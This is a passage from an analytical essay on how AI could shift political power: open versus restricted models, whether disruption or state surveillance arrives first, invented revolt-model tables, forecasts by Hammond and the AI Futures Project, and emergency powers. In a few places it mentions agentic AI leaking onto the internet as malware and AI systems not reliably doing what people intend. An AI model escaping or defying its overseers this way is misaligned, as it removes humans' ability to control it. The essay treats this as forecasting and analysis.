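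Restricted access lets a company block dangerous requests, but it also leaves the company and its government to decide who gets the most useful technology. That could give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues see as a risk factor for coups.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest models on sale, and presumably further behind the models companies keep for themselves. Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of models tuned for them, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. Even so, restricting closed models probably delays the spread of an ability by only months.

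Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that releasing AI models openly would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but by July 2025 he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to spread AI widely and strengthen defences, partly because they doubt that governments could contain it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead want governments to keep the most capable models away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they control uranium. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, and proposed other ways to share their benefits.

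In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond calls open models an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he warns that if dangerous abilities spread faster than defences, openness could lead to the surveillance state that supporters of open models fear most.

Releasing a model is harder to undo than withholding it, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. This favours caution when the model could help someone make a pathogen. But someone who uses exclusive access to a model to seize power may not give up that power, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to release a model.

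One compromise is to give defenders early access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available. This approach suits software because many flaws can be fixed in a few months. However, it lets a private company decide which defenders get access, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

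Governments can also restrict the materials for an attack instead of the AI. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not own the machines. An attacker with an open model would then still need a supplier to accept the order. This would make it safer to leave general-purpose models open, at least for biology. Hackers need no such supplier, so for cyberattacks the choice between open and restricted access is harder to avoid.

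## Which capabilities arrive first

Giving defenders a new model a few months before everyone else helps only if the order of events matters. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Hammond argues that it matters a great deal. He thinks AI need only match human experts to overwhelm existing institutions, because companies could then run billions of copies as workers, and thousands of years' worth of economic change might happen within months. Governments could break down before anyone built superintelligence, and people would then face it without the institutions they needed to manage it.

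### When an effect arrives

A capability changes a society only when enough people use it. So:

**arrival of an effect = date the capability exists + adoption lag**

If a model that can replace most call centre staff exists in 2027, and employers take four years to reorganise around it, the job losses arrive in 2031. The order depends on the difference between two such dates:

**gap = arrival of disruption − arrival of control**

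Rulers have working surveillance before the disruption comes if the gap is positive, but not if it is negative. Companies sell most AI products worldwide, so capabilities tend to become available at similar times across countries. Adoption lags differ much more because they depend on a country's laws, employers, police and existing equipment. The same technology can therefore produce a positive gap in one country and a negative gap in its neighbour.

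Both dates are simplifications. Use spreads gradually, and a country may suffer cheap cyberattacks years before it suffers mass unemployment.

### Why disruption might come first

Private organisations have taken up AI quickly. In 2025, 88% of organisations used AI, according to a finding from Stanford University's AI Index reported in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). Governments are often much slower. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

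The 88% includes organisations that use AI in only one part of their work, so it can make adoption look deeper than it is. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A company can give all its staff a chatbot in a month and still take years to reorganise so that it needs fewer people.

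Attackers can put new capabilities to use soonest. A criminal with a new hacking tool can use it without a budget, a tender or a lawyer's approval, while the ministry he attacks may need all three before it can buy a defence.

The law can also delay a government's use of AI. Hammond argues that constitutional rights may stop the police from using a tool that private companies use every day, although US agencies can get round some limits by buying commercial data.

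AI can do office work before it can replace police on the street, because office work doesn't require a body. In Hammond's forecast, office jobs start to disappear in large numbers around 2028–31, while general-purpose robots don't arrive until 2036–39. In the meantime, policing becomes relatively more expensive because police pay has to keep up with wages in industries that machines have made more productive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. For several years, a government might know exactly who was organising against it but be unable to afford enough officers to arrest them. The cost of repression, κ in Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt model, could therefore rise before it fell.

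### Why control might come first

Some of the means of control are already in place. Chinese police were buying facial recognition in the 2010s, before useful language models existed.

Mass surveillance may also require less capable AI than mass unemployment would. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared how capable models would have to be to cause different harms. He thought large-scale phishing would need models hardly better than existing ones, mass surveillance would probably need slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. This ranking only partly supports the view that control comes first, because it places phishing, a form of disruption, before surveillance.

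Which capabilities arrive first depends partly on how much their users mind mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They expect errors like these to slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But a police force that doesn't care about arresting innocent people, as in Xinjiang, has no such reason to wait.

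Surveillance also requires fewer people to agree, because one ministry can order a national system, while mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise. If each of 1,000 employers has a one-in-five chance of reorganising in any year, about half will have done so after three years and nearly 90% after ten. A ministry with the same yearly chance of buying a surveillance system might buy one next month, but it has about a one-in-nine chance of still having bought nothing after ten years. A single buyer therefore makes the arrival of control less predictable, and makes it faster only if that buyer is determined.

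Autocrats are often determined, and they can prepare for trouble before it starts. China's regulators published draft rules for chatbots within five months of ChatGPT's release, when very few people had lost their jobs to the technology.

### One system that does both

A general AI model that can replace either an insurance clerk or an intelligence analyst can probably replace the other, because both jobs involve reading files, comparing them and picking out the ones that look wrong. This isn't true of narrower technologies such as facial recognition, which can't do an accountant's job, or the threshing machine, which can't find a rioter. Carlini worries about "AI employees" that would take people's jobs and would also never object to an unethical request.

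If one model makes disruption and control possible at the same time, the gap between their arrivals is the difference between their adoption lags. Hammond expects those lags to shrink. He forecasts that general systems will learn to imitate people by watching them work, so companies will no longer have to build special software for each job. A ministry could use the same method to automate its analysts. Disruption and control might then arrive within months of each other, and their order would depend on whether the police already had cameras or the courts acted quickly.

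### An illustration with three countries

The figures below are invented. Automated surveillance becomes possible everywhere in year 1, and AI that can replace most office workers arrives in year 3. The autocracy already has cameras and databases, and it orders state-owned firms to keep their staff for a while. In the rich democracy, employers automate quickly, but courts and parliament delay surveillance. The weak state can barely run a police force, and it loses jobs when foreign companies automate work they used to send there.

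| Country | Lag for control | Control arrives | Lag for job losses | Job losses arrive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with installed surveillance | 1 year | Year 2 | 5 years | Year 8 | +6 |
| Rich democracy | 8 years | Year 9 | 2 years | Year 5 | −4 |
| Weak state | 14 years | Year 15 | 4 years | Year 7 | −8 |

The revolt model can show what difference the order of job losses and surveillance makes. As before, θ is the rich minority's share of income, μ and κ are the shares of the economy that revolution and repression destroy, and the majority gains from revolt when θ > μ. All three countries start with θ = 0.4, μ = 0.5 and κ = 0.6. Job losses raise θ to 0.8, and they raise μ to 0.6 because rebels would struggle to run automated industries. Surveillance lowers κ to 0.1. Total income is 100 before any revolt or repression.

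| Country and years | θ | μ | κ | Poor, no revolt | Poor after revolt | Rich if they concede | Rich if they repress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, 0–1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | No need | No need | Calm |
| Autocracy, 2–7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 50 | No need | No need | Calm |
| Autocracy, 8 onwards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 72 | Repression |
| Democracy, 0–4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | No need | No need | Calm |
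| Democracy, 5–8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 32 | Concession |
| Democracy, 9 onwards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 72 | Repression, unless the concession lasts |
| Weak state, 0–6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | No need | No need | Calm |
| Weak state, 7–14 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 | Can't collect the taxes | 32 | Revolt or ruinous repression |
| Weak state, 15 onwards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 | Can't collect the taxes | 72 | Repression |

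In the autocracy, people have no reason to revolt until year 8, and by then their rulers can repress them at little loss. Repression destroys a tenth of the poor's 20, leaving them with 18.

The rich don't rule a democracy outright, so the question in this part of the model is whether the owners of AI would gain by getting round the vote. For four years, repression would cost the rich more than a concession, and the majority can demand a transfer of 20, which would double its income. In year 9 repression becomes cheap, and the rich could stop a monthly payment. If the majority had demanded shares worth 20 instead, θ would be 0.6, equal to μ, and the majority would no longer gain by revolting. The owners might still want the shares back, so much would depend on the courts.

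The weak state can't make the same offer, because it can't collect the taxes to pay for it. Either revolution or repression would destroy 60% of the economy, reducing income from 100 to 40. There probably wouldn't be a government left in year 15 to buy a surveillance system.

These results depend on the lags. If the autocracy took nine years to install its surveillance instead of one, the job losses would come two years before control, and its rulers would do better to concede. If the democracy needed only one year, the majority would never have its four years of leverage. All three countries end with the same θ, μ and κ. The order matters because of what people can win or destroy between the two dates, though a gain helps them later only if it lasts.

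Real job losses wouldn't all happen in one year, and governments would get some warning from employers' plans. Gradual change might give the democracy time to concede, or give the owners of AI time to prepare to resist.

### Hammond's forecast after three years

Hammond's September 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation is an unusually detailed timeline of a future in which disruption comes first. It describes what he expected if the US government changed little. Only its first period, 2024–27, is nearly over, but some predictions for later periods can already be compared with events.

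He expected the vast majority of online content to become synthetic between 2024 and 2027. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite classified about half of the newest English-language articles in its sample as AI-written. He also expected news organisations and Hollywood to be the first industries to fight AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025. But copyright has not faded as he predicted. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

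He also expected websites to restrict access to keep out bots. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. He also predicted a rush to nationalise computing, which has barely begun. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but private companies still own most large data centres.

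His most dramatic prediction for these years was that weakly agentic AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers with intelligent malware. This would remind experts of the Morris worm, which copied itself across thousands of machines in 1988. Something like the leak has happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses three incidents involving OpenAI, at the AI platform Hugging Face, the software library RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. These incidents occurred at particular services and did not amount to a worm.

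Hammond's economic forecast for the period was too strong. He compared AI's effect on companies to the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s, but employment figures do not yet show anything on that scale. US unemployment is at 4%, and AI's clearest effect has been a fall in the hiring of young people.

Some of his forecasts for 2028–31 have come true early, including the shortage of data centres. Others look doubtful. He expected open models to fall further behind the best closed ones, but they are still only months behind. He thought Washington would require safety tests for the most powerful models, but the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. He also predicted that the largest models would be easy to control, which the incidents with OpenAI's agents call into question.

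In Hammond's scenario for 2032–35, agencies can't keep up with the economy, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and tax audits collapse. Courts in several countries have already received hundreds of filings containing citations invented by AI. The US tax agency has also lost capacity, though not because of AI. It lost about a quarter of its staff in early 2025 when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce.

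Besides robots, Hammond predicted that in 2036–39 neighbourhoods would pool their door cameras and drones into private surveillance networks. In an early version of this, the US company Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to residents' associations as well as police departments. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's national network for immigration cases. Hammond expected private security to replace a retreating state, but here the state gained access to a private company's records.

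Nobody can yet check his picture of the 2040s, in which some countries are police states or Gulf-style monarchies, others are failed states, and others are open societies with efficient digital governments like Estonia's. In this picture, the United States survives as a patchwork of small, largely self-governing jurisdictions.

The record so far counts against Hammond's order of events, at least for the United States. Federal agencies were using face recognition and phone location data on the streets before AI had caused large job losses. Hammond did warn that liberal governments would be tempted to clamp down, but he expected this to happen after they realised that AI threatened their authority. He has predicted technology better than politics, a pattern Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed in a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. They thought Kokotajlo's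 technical predictions were "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong, and he accepted that assessment.

### Decades of diffusion or a breakthrough in 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for long adoption lags. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little by putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. To gain more, they had to redesign the building around the production line and change how they hired, trained and managed people.

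They also distinguish between releasing a feature and getting people to use it. OpenAI could give hundreds of millions of people access to its "thinking" models at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Vinsel (2026) says in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) thinks the framework holds unless something breaks the historical pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly.

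The AI Futures Project expects that break very soon. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its forecasts have moved a long way in a year:

- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's central estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
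- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

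Lifland and colleagues' main reason for the November change was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

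This puts a lot of weight on one estimate of one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group's other methods give similar dates, mostly between early 2027 and mid-2028, though several use evidence from the same company. Its earlier scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

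Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower AI progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

Todd's comparison is good evidence that capabilities will arrive early, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about how long adoption takes. AI could become able to do all white-collar work in 2027 and employers could still take until the 2040s to reorganise around it. The disagreement is over whether better AI would shorten that delay. An AI that could watch an office and take over its work unaided would remove many of the difficulties that slowed electrification, but not licensing laws, union contracts or a customer's right to sue. Narayanan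 and Kapoor think such outside limits would hold back even an AI that could improve itself. Up to late 2026, technical progress has been rapid but has had little effect on total employment. That fits their account of adoption better, but it can't show what would happen after a break of the kind Lifland and colleagues expect.

If adoption takes decades, job losses come slowly enough for governments to respond, and rulers who already own cameras and databases can add AI to them gradually. Control would probably come before disruption in autocracies. Democracies would have years to decide what their police may use, but they could also drift into mass surveillance without making any single large decision. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance and concentration of power among the risks that deserve more attention if they are right.

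If Lifland and colleagues are right, the capabilities for disruption and control will arrive almost together, and a few AI companies will have them first. Those companies, and any government that worked with them, could use their best systems for strategy or surveillance before ordinary employers had access. Control by a small group might then come before mass unemployment, even in a democracy. The lead might be short, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training these systems. They add that companies are not on track to make the systems reliably do what people intend. If the systems didn't, rulers and citizens alike might be unable to use them for their own ends.

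Faster adoption would also leave less time between the two effects. In the invented democracy, suppose one general system makes both job replacement and surveillance possible in year 3. With the original lags, job losses arrive in year 5 and control in year 11, which gives the majority six years to win something lasting. If both lags were a quarter as long, the majority would have only 18 months.

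### Choosing the order

One country can do little to change when a capability first exists, but it can speed up or slow its adoption. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a more ambitious policy, differential technological development, which would delay dangerous technologies while funding research that makes the world safer. The paper warns that it may be hard to get enough countries and companies to cooperate.

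Institutions need preparation as well as defences. In his August 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond says that liberal governments must adopt AI, give up functions that it makes obsolete and negotiate a new social contract. Some preparations would not require governments to watch their citizens more closely. For example, a court could learn to sort AI-written lawsuits before they arrive in large numbers, a tax office could decide who must act on a fraud alert before it buys fraud-detection software, and a welfare agency could build a system able to pay millions of newly unemployed people.

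Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They warn governments against adopting AI too quickly, as New York City did when it released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. They also warn against waiting too long, because people will turn to private chatbots for help with taxes and benefits, and nobody will be accountable for the answers.

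Critics doubt that defence can keep up with every threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this strategy needs effective defences against every weapon of mass destruction, which it considers unlikely. Defences also have to reach people in time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) lists the steps needed after a biological attack if vaccinating people beforehand was impossible: detecting the attack, identifying the organism, developing and testing a remedy, making perhaps billions of doses and distributing them before the disease takes hold. Leaders also have to make the right decision in time, and an attacker could target their ability to do so.

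A head start may help less as AI progress speeds up. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technology that helps countries build nuclear weapons secretly and technology that detects them. Over ten years, a very large investment in detection removes almost all the risk if AI progress is limited, about 64% if it is disruptive, and 37.5% if it is transformative. In the transformative case, export controls and limits on access to AI models reduce the risk more than better detectors do. The numbers depend on assumed growth rates, but the reasoning applies to other defences that have to catch up with an advancing threat.

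A defence can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours developing protective technologies, but uses missile defence as a cautionary example. A nuclear power with a perfect shield could strike without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready.

Slowing technology down could backfire too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that large organisations, such as governments, get each new capability T years before small groups do. If capabilities grow by a fraction g each year, small groups have 1/(1 + g)^T of what large organisations have. Suppose AI also gives them a fraction x of the rest. Then:

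**small groups' share = (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x**

If small groups are 20 years behind large organisations and get no help from AI, they have 55% of the large organisations' capabilities when growth is 3% a year, but only 31% when it is 6%. Faster science therefore keeps governments further ahead of terrorists. If AI gives small groups half of what they lack (x = 0.5), the figures become 78% and 66%, so faster science widens the gap by only half as much. This is reassuring only if the large organisations are the defenders, because a government that represses its own people would have the same lead over them.

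Surveillance raises that difficulty because it is both a defence against small groups and a tool of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that surveillance might prevent harm where many people have access to advanced AI, and asks how to design it with little risk of abuse. Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy and institutions that preserve meaningful human oversight. A democracy can refuse to buy a surveillance system until these safeguards are working, but that will be hard if a serious attack happens first.

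Autocrats can also choose which capabilities come first, as China's leaders did after the Arab Spring, and they have fewer people to persuade. A policy of putting defensive uses first may therefore work best for governments that use "defence" to mean protecting their own rule.

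## How disorder leads to tighter control, and when control lasts

Governments often write security rules within weeks of a crisis and leave them in place for decades. If AI makes attacks cheap or causes mass unemployment before governments have prepared, the rules they adopt in a hurry could outlast the crisis.

### Security after 11 September

The main example in Hammond's August 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before then, travellers barely noticed airport security, and people could drive between Canada and the US without a passport. Then 19 terrorists killed almost 3,000 people in a few hours, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and an airline passenger, Richard Reid, tried to light a bomb hidden in his shoe. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, just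 over six weeks after 11 September.

Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, because people drove instead. The fear of terrorism later faded, but the security measures stayed, and officials turned some of them against domestic threats. Ordinary passengers at American airports had to take off their shoes until July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt.

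Congress did take back some powers. The NSA had used the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, Congress ended it in 2015, and the section of the law used to justify it lapsed in 2020. But this required a leak as well as a change in the public mood, because voters can't object to a programme they don't know about.

Hammond explains why such measures apply to everyone with an idea from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls it minority rule. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared places ban peanuts altogether. Security can work the same way. Suppose a share p of people would carry out an attack, each attack does damage D, and screening one person costs c. If screening stops every attack, it pays to screen everyone when:

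**p × D > c**

If one person in ten million would attack and do $100 million of damage, screening everyone is worth up to $10 a person. If AI lets the same attacker do $10 billion of damage, screening is worth up to $1,000 a person. AI could also lower c, the cost of screening each person, since a camera that analyses faces and movements costs less than a guard. Both changes favour universal screening even if people become no more violent. But c includes only money here, and counting the loss of privacy, or the danger that a later government will misuse the system, could reverse the result.

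### What emergency powers do to democracies

About 90% of constitutions define what a government may do in an emergency. Usually it can suspend some rights and act with fewer checks from parliament and the courts. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments did so during the Covid pandemic.

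Emergency powers have become easier to use in some ways. Among countries with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017, and the share that listed natural or national disasters as grounds rose from 7% to 38%. But more constitutions now require someone else to approve the declaration (56%, up from 44%). Only about 36% set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension. In the Roman Republic, emergency rule expired after six months. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension should need a larger majority in parliament than the last, so that a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency.

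Terrorism makes governments more likely to declare a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and the members of the main organisation of Muslim-majority states. Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike such declarations. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Those countries may only have had more dangerous enemies, but the result gives little support to the idea that emergency powers stop terrorism.

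In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil if the country was also in an economic crisis. Widespread job losses from AI could therefore make a government more likely to use emergency powers against protests it might otherwise have tolerated.

Democracies often come out of periods of disorder weaker. Hunter (2016), in *Terrorism Civil Liberties and Political Rights*, examined 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007 and found that terrorism reduced civil liberties and political rights, more in some types of democracy than in others. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy had a 4% chance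 of eroding in a normal year, its chance under a state of emergency would be 7%.

It is hard to tell how much of that increase the emergency powers cause. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis itself may damage democracy whether or not he declares one. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found that emergencies declared over natural disasters in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events inside the country were. One likely reason is that a leader can blame his opponents for a riot but not for an earthquake. Cyberattacks by domestic groups and riots over layoffs would both count as man-made events. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, opposition parties could investigate the government,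 and the emergency rules were well designed.

### Powers kept and powers returned

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines five countries that had been democracies for at least 15 years before becoming less democratic: Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea. Because the study includes only countries where democracy declined, it can't show how often emergencies lead to decline, but it does show how leaders use emergencies.

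In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. His government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, closed media outlets and removed elected mayors. The government held a referendum while the emergency restricted political activity, and the result replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The emergency ended in 2018, but parliament extended several of its powers by ordinary law, and the new constitution let Erdoğan keep ruling by decree.

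From 2015, Hungary's government declared and extended emergencies over migration, then Covid, then the war in Ukraine, and often used its emergency powers for unrelated purposes. According to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, the March 2020 law that let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely also allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting about Covid.

India is the best example of a country that recovered, and the Tobin Project's *When Democracy Breaks* counts it among the clearest cases of a broken democracy restoring itself. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents, censored the press and amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the declaration. In 1977 she called an election and lost it. The next government reversed the amendment and narrowed the grounds for declaring an emergency. Gandhi may have called the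 election partly because censorship kept her from seeing how unpopular she was, a mistake that a leader with better information from AI might not make.

South Korean lawmakers ended President Yoon's martial law within hours, and he later lost office. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes this to rapid public protest, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Automated forces would not have hesitated unless someone had designed them to.

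Elections can also end an emergency and later bring one back. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney warned that this put the United States in the company of eroding democracies, though they thought American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's. President Biden ended the emergency when he took office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025.

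Competent administration seems to protect democracies better than strong police. According to a V-Dem brief, Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning (2025) found that administrative capacity reduces the risk of democratic breakdown more than coercive capacity does, especially when an elected leader is dismantling democracy. This is another reason to prepare courts, tax offices and welfare agencies for AI.

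### Learning from unrest abroad

A government can tighten control in response to disorder in other countries. In February 2011, after revolts in Tunisia and Egypt, anonymous messages online urged people in Chinese cities to gather for a "Jasmine Revolution". Police filled the meeting places and detained dozens of activists and lawyers, and few protesters came. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond treats China's expansion of internet surveillance as a response to those revolts.

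China's budget only partly fits this account. In 2011 China planned to spend about 624 billion yuan on public security, more than the 601 billion it planned for defence. But public security spending includes ordinary policing, and it had already overtaken defence the year before, after deadly riots in Tibet and Xinjiang. The Arab Spring probably reinforced an existing policy. If AI causes unrest in a few countries first, autocrats elsewhere could likewise use it as a reason to expand surveillance, so the tightest control may not emerge in the countries that had the unrest.

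### When private bodies keep order

A state may also be too weak to respond. In his September 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes a future in which people who want safety buy it from companies, gated communities and privately run cities. Checkpoints scan vehicles entering a city for contraband and record who is in them, and sensors check the sewage for engineered pathogens. Militias rob people who live outside the secure zones, so few people travel there unless they can afford guards.

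Companies could watch residents of such places as closely as a police state would, because constitutional rights bind companies less than governments and a company can exclude anyone who refuses its terms. Residents could move to a city with gentler rules only if one would admit them, and poorer people would have the fewest choices.

Hammond doesn't expect this arrangement to last. In his second essay, he argues that a patchwork of small jurisdictions would be open to conquest, and that its members would have strong reasons to merge, as European principalities did when they became nation states. One reason is that merging leaves them with less border to guard. Four square territories, each 10 kilometres across, have 160 kilometres of border in total, but only 80 if they merge into one larger square. The merged state can protect the same people at half the cost or spend what it saves on an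 army, which gives its neighbours a reason to merge as well.

Medieval Iceland relied on private enforcement for three centuries. From about 930 it had laws and courts but no king, army or police, so victims and the chieftains who backed them had to enforce judgments themselves. Iceland's distance from any invader helped the system survive. By the 1200s, however, a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and they fought one another until Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king in 1262–64. Somalia changed much faster. After its state collapsed in 1991, businesses in Mogadishu paid for militias attached to local Islamic courts. The courts joined forces and took the city in 2006, and Ethiopia invaded before the end of the year.

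These cases support Hammond's view that private order tends to produce a new central power, though they don't show how soon. With AI, a larger territory might save less on defence, because drones and cyberattacks can cross any border. Cheap defensive weapons could also help a small city hold out. Private security can be stable as long as a state backs it, as in today's shopping centres and airports, where a guard company that tried to seize the building would have to face the police.

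### When control comes first

East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history before its final crisis began. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 staff and roughly twice as many informants, together around one for every 60 residents. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save the government. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

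Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria also had a secret police force that people feared, and it survived more than a decade of civil war. But in late 2024 rebels took the capital in less than two weeks. Many of Assad's badly paid soldiers abandoned their posts, and Russia and Iran, which had rescued him before, were too stretched to do so again.

Later disruption can therefore unseat rulers who already have surveillance, but in both cases the rulers fell after losing foreign support and their own forces' willingness to fight. Unemployment caused by AI might not lead to either loss. It could even make the police more loyal, because an officer with no other job prospects has more to lose by disobeying.

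Cyberattacks threaten the means of control more directly. After a disputed election in Belarus in 2020, hackers who called themselves the Cyber Partisans copied police and passport databases and published officials' personal details. President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power because his security forces remained loyal. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that hackers could disable an automated force or even take command of it. Rulers who replace disobedient soldiers with software would depend on their engineers to keep intruders out.

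### Why a dictatorship might last

Lock-in is a distribution of power that can no longer be reversed in practice. Past dictatorships fell short of this, and the economist Bryan Caplan asked why in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter he first outlined on the website Econlib (2005). Nazi Germany was defeated in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its control over daily life after Mao. There is little to fear if totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature, but if these regimes were merely unlucky, a later one could learn from their mistakes.

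Caplan thinks such a regime can last only if each new leader is as committed as the one before. But a regime that competes with freer countries will fall behind unless it lets its future leaders see how those countries work, and what they see may weaken their belief in their own system. He concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and moves towards a world government, which would leave no rivals to learn from.

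The table uses invented risks to show how much succession affects whether strict control lasts. It gives the chance that a regime stays equally strict if each leader rules for 20 years and each succession carries the same risk of loosening control.

| Risk at each succession | After one succession | After a century | After a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 8% |
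| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

A technology that made succession only fairly reliable could help a dictatorship last a century, but lasting a thousand years would require almost perfect reliability.

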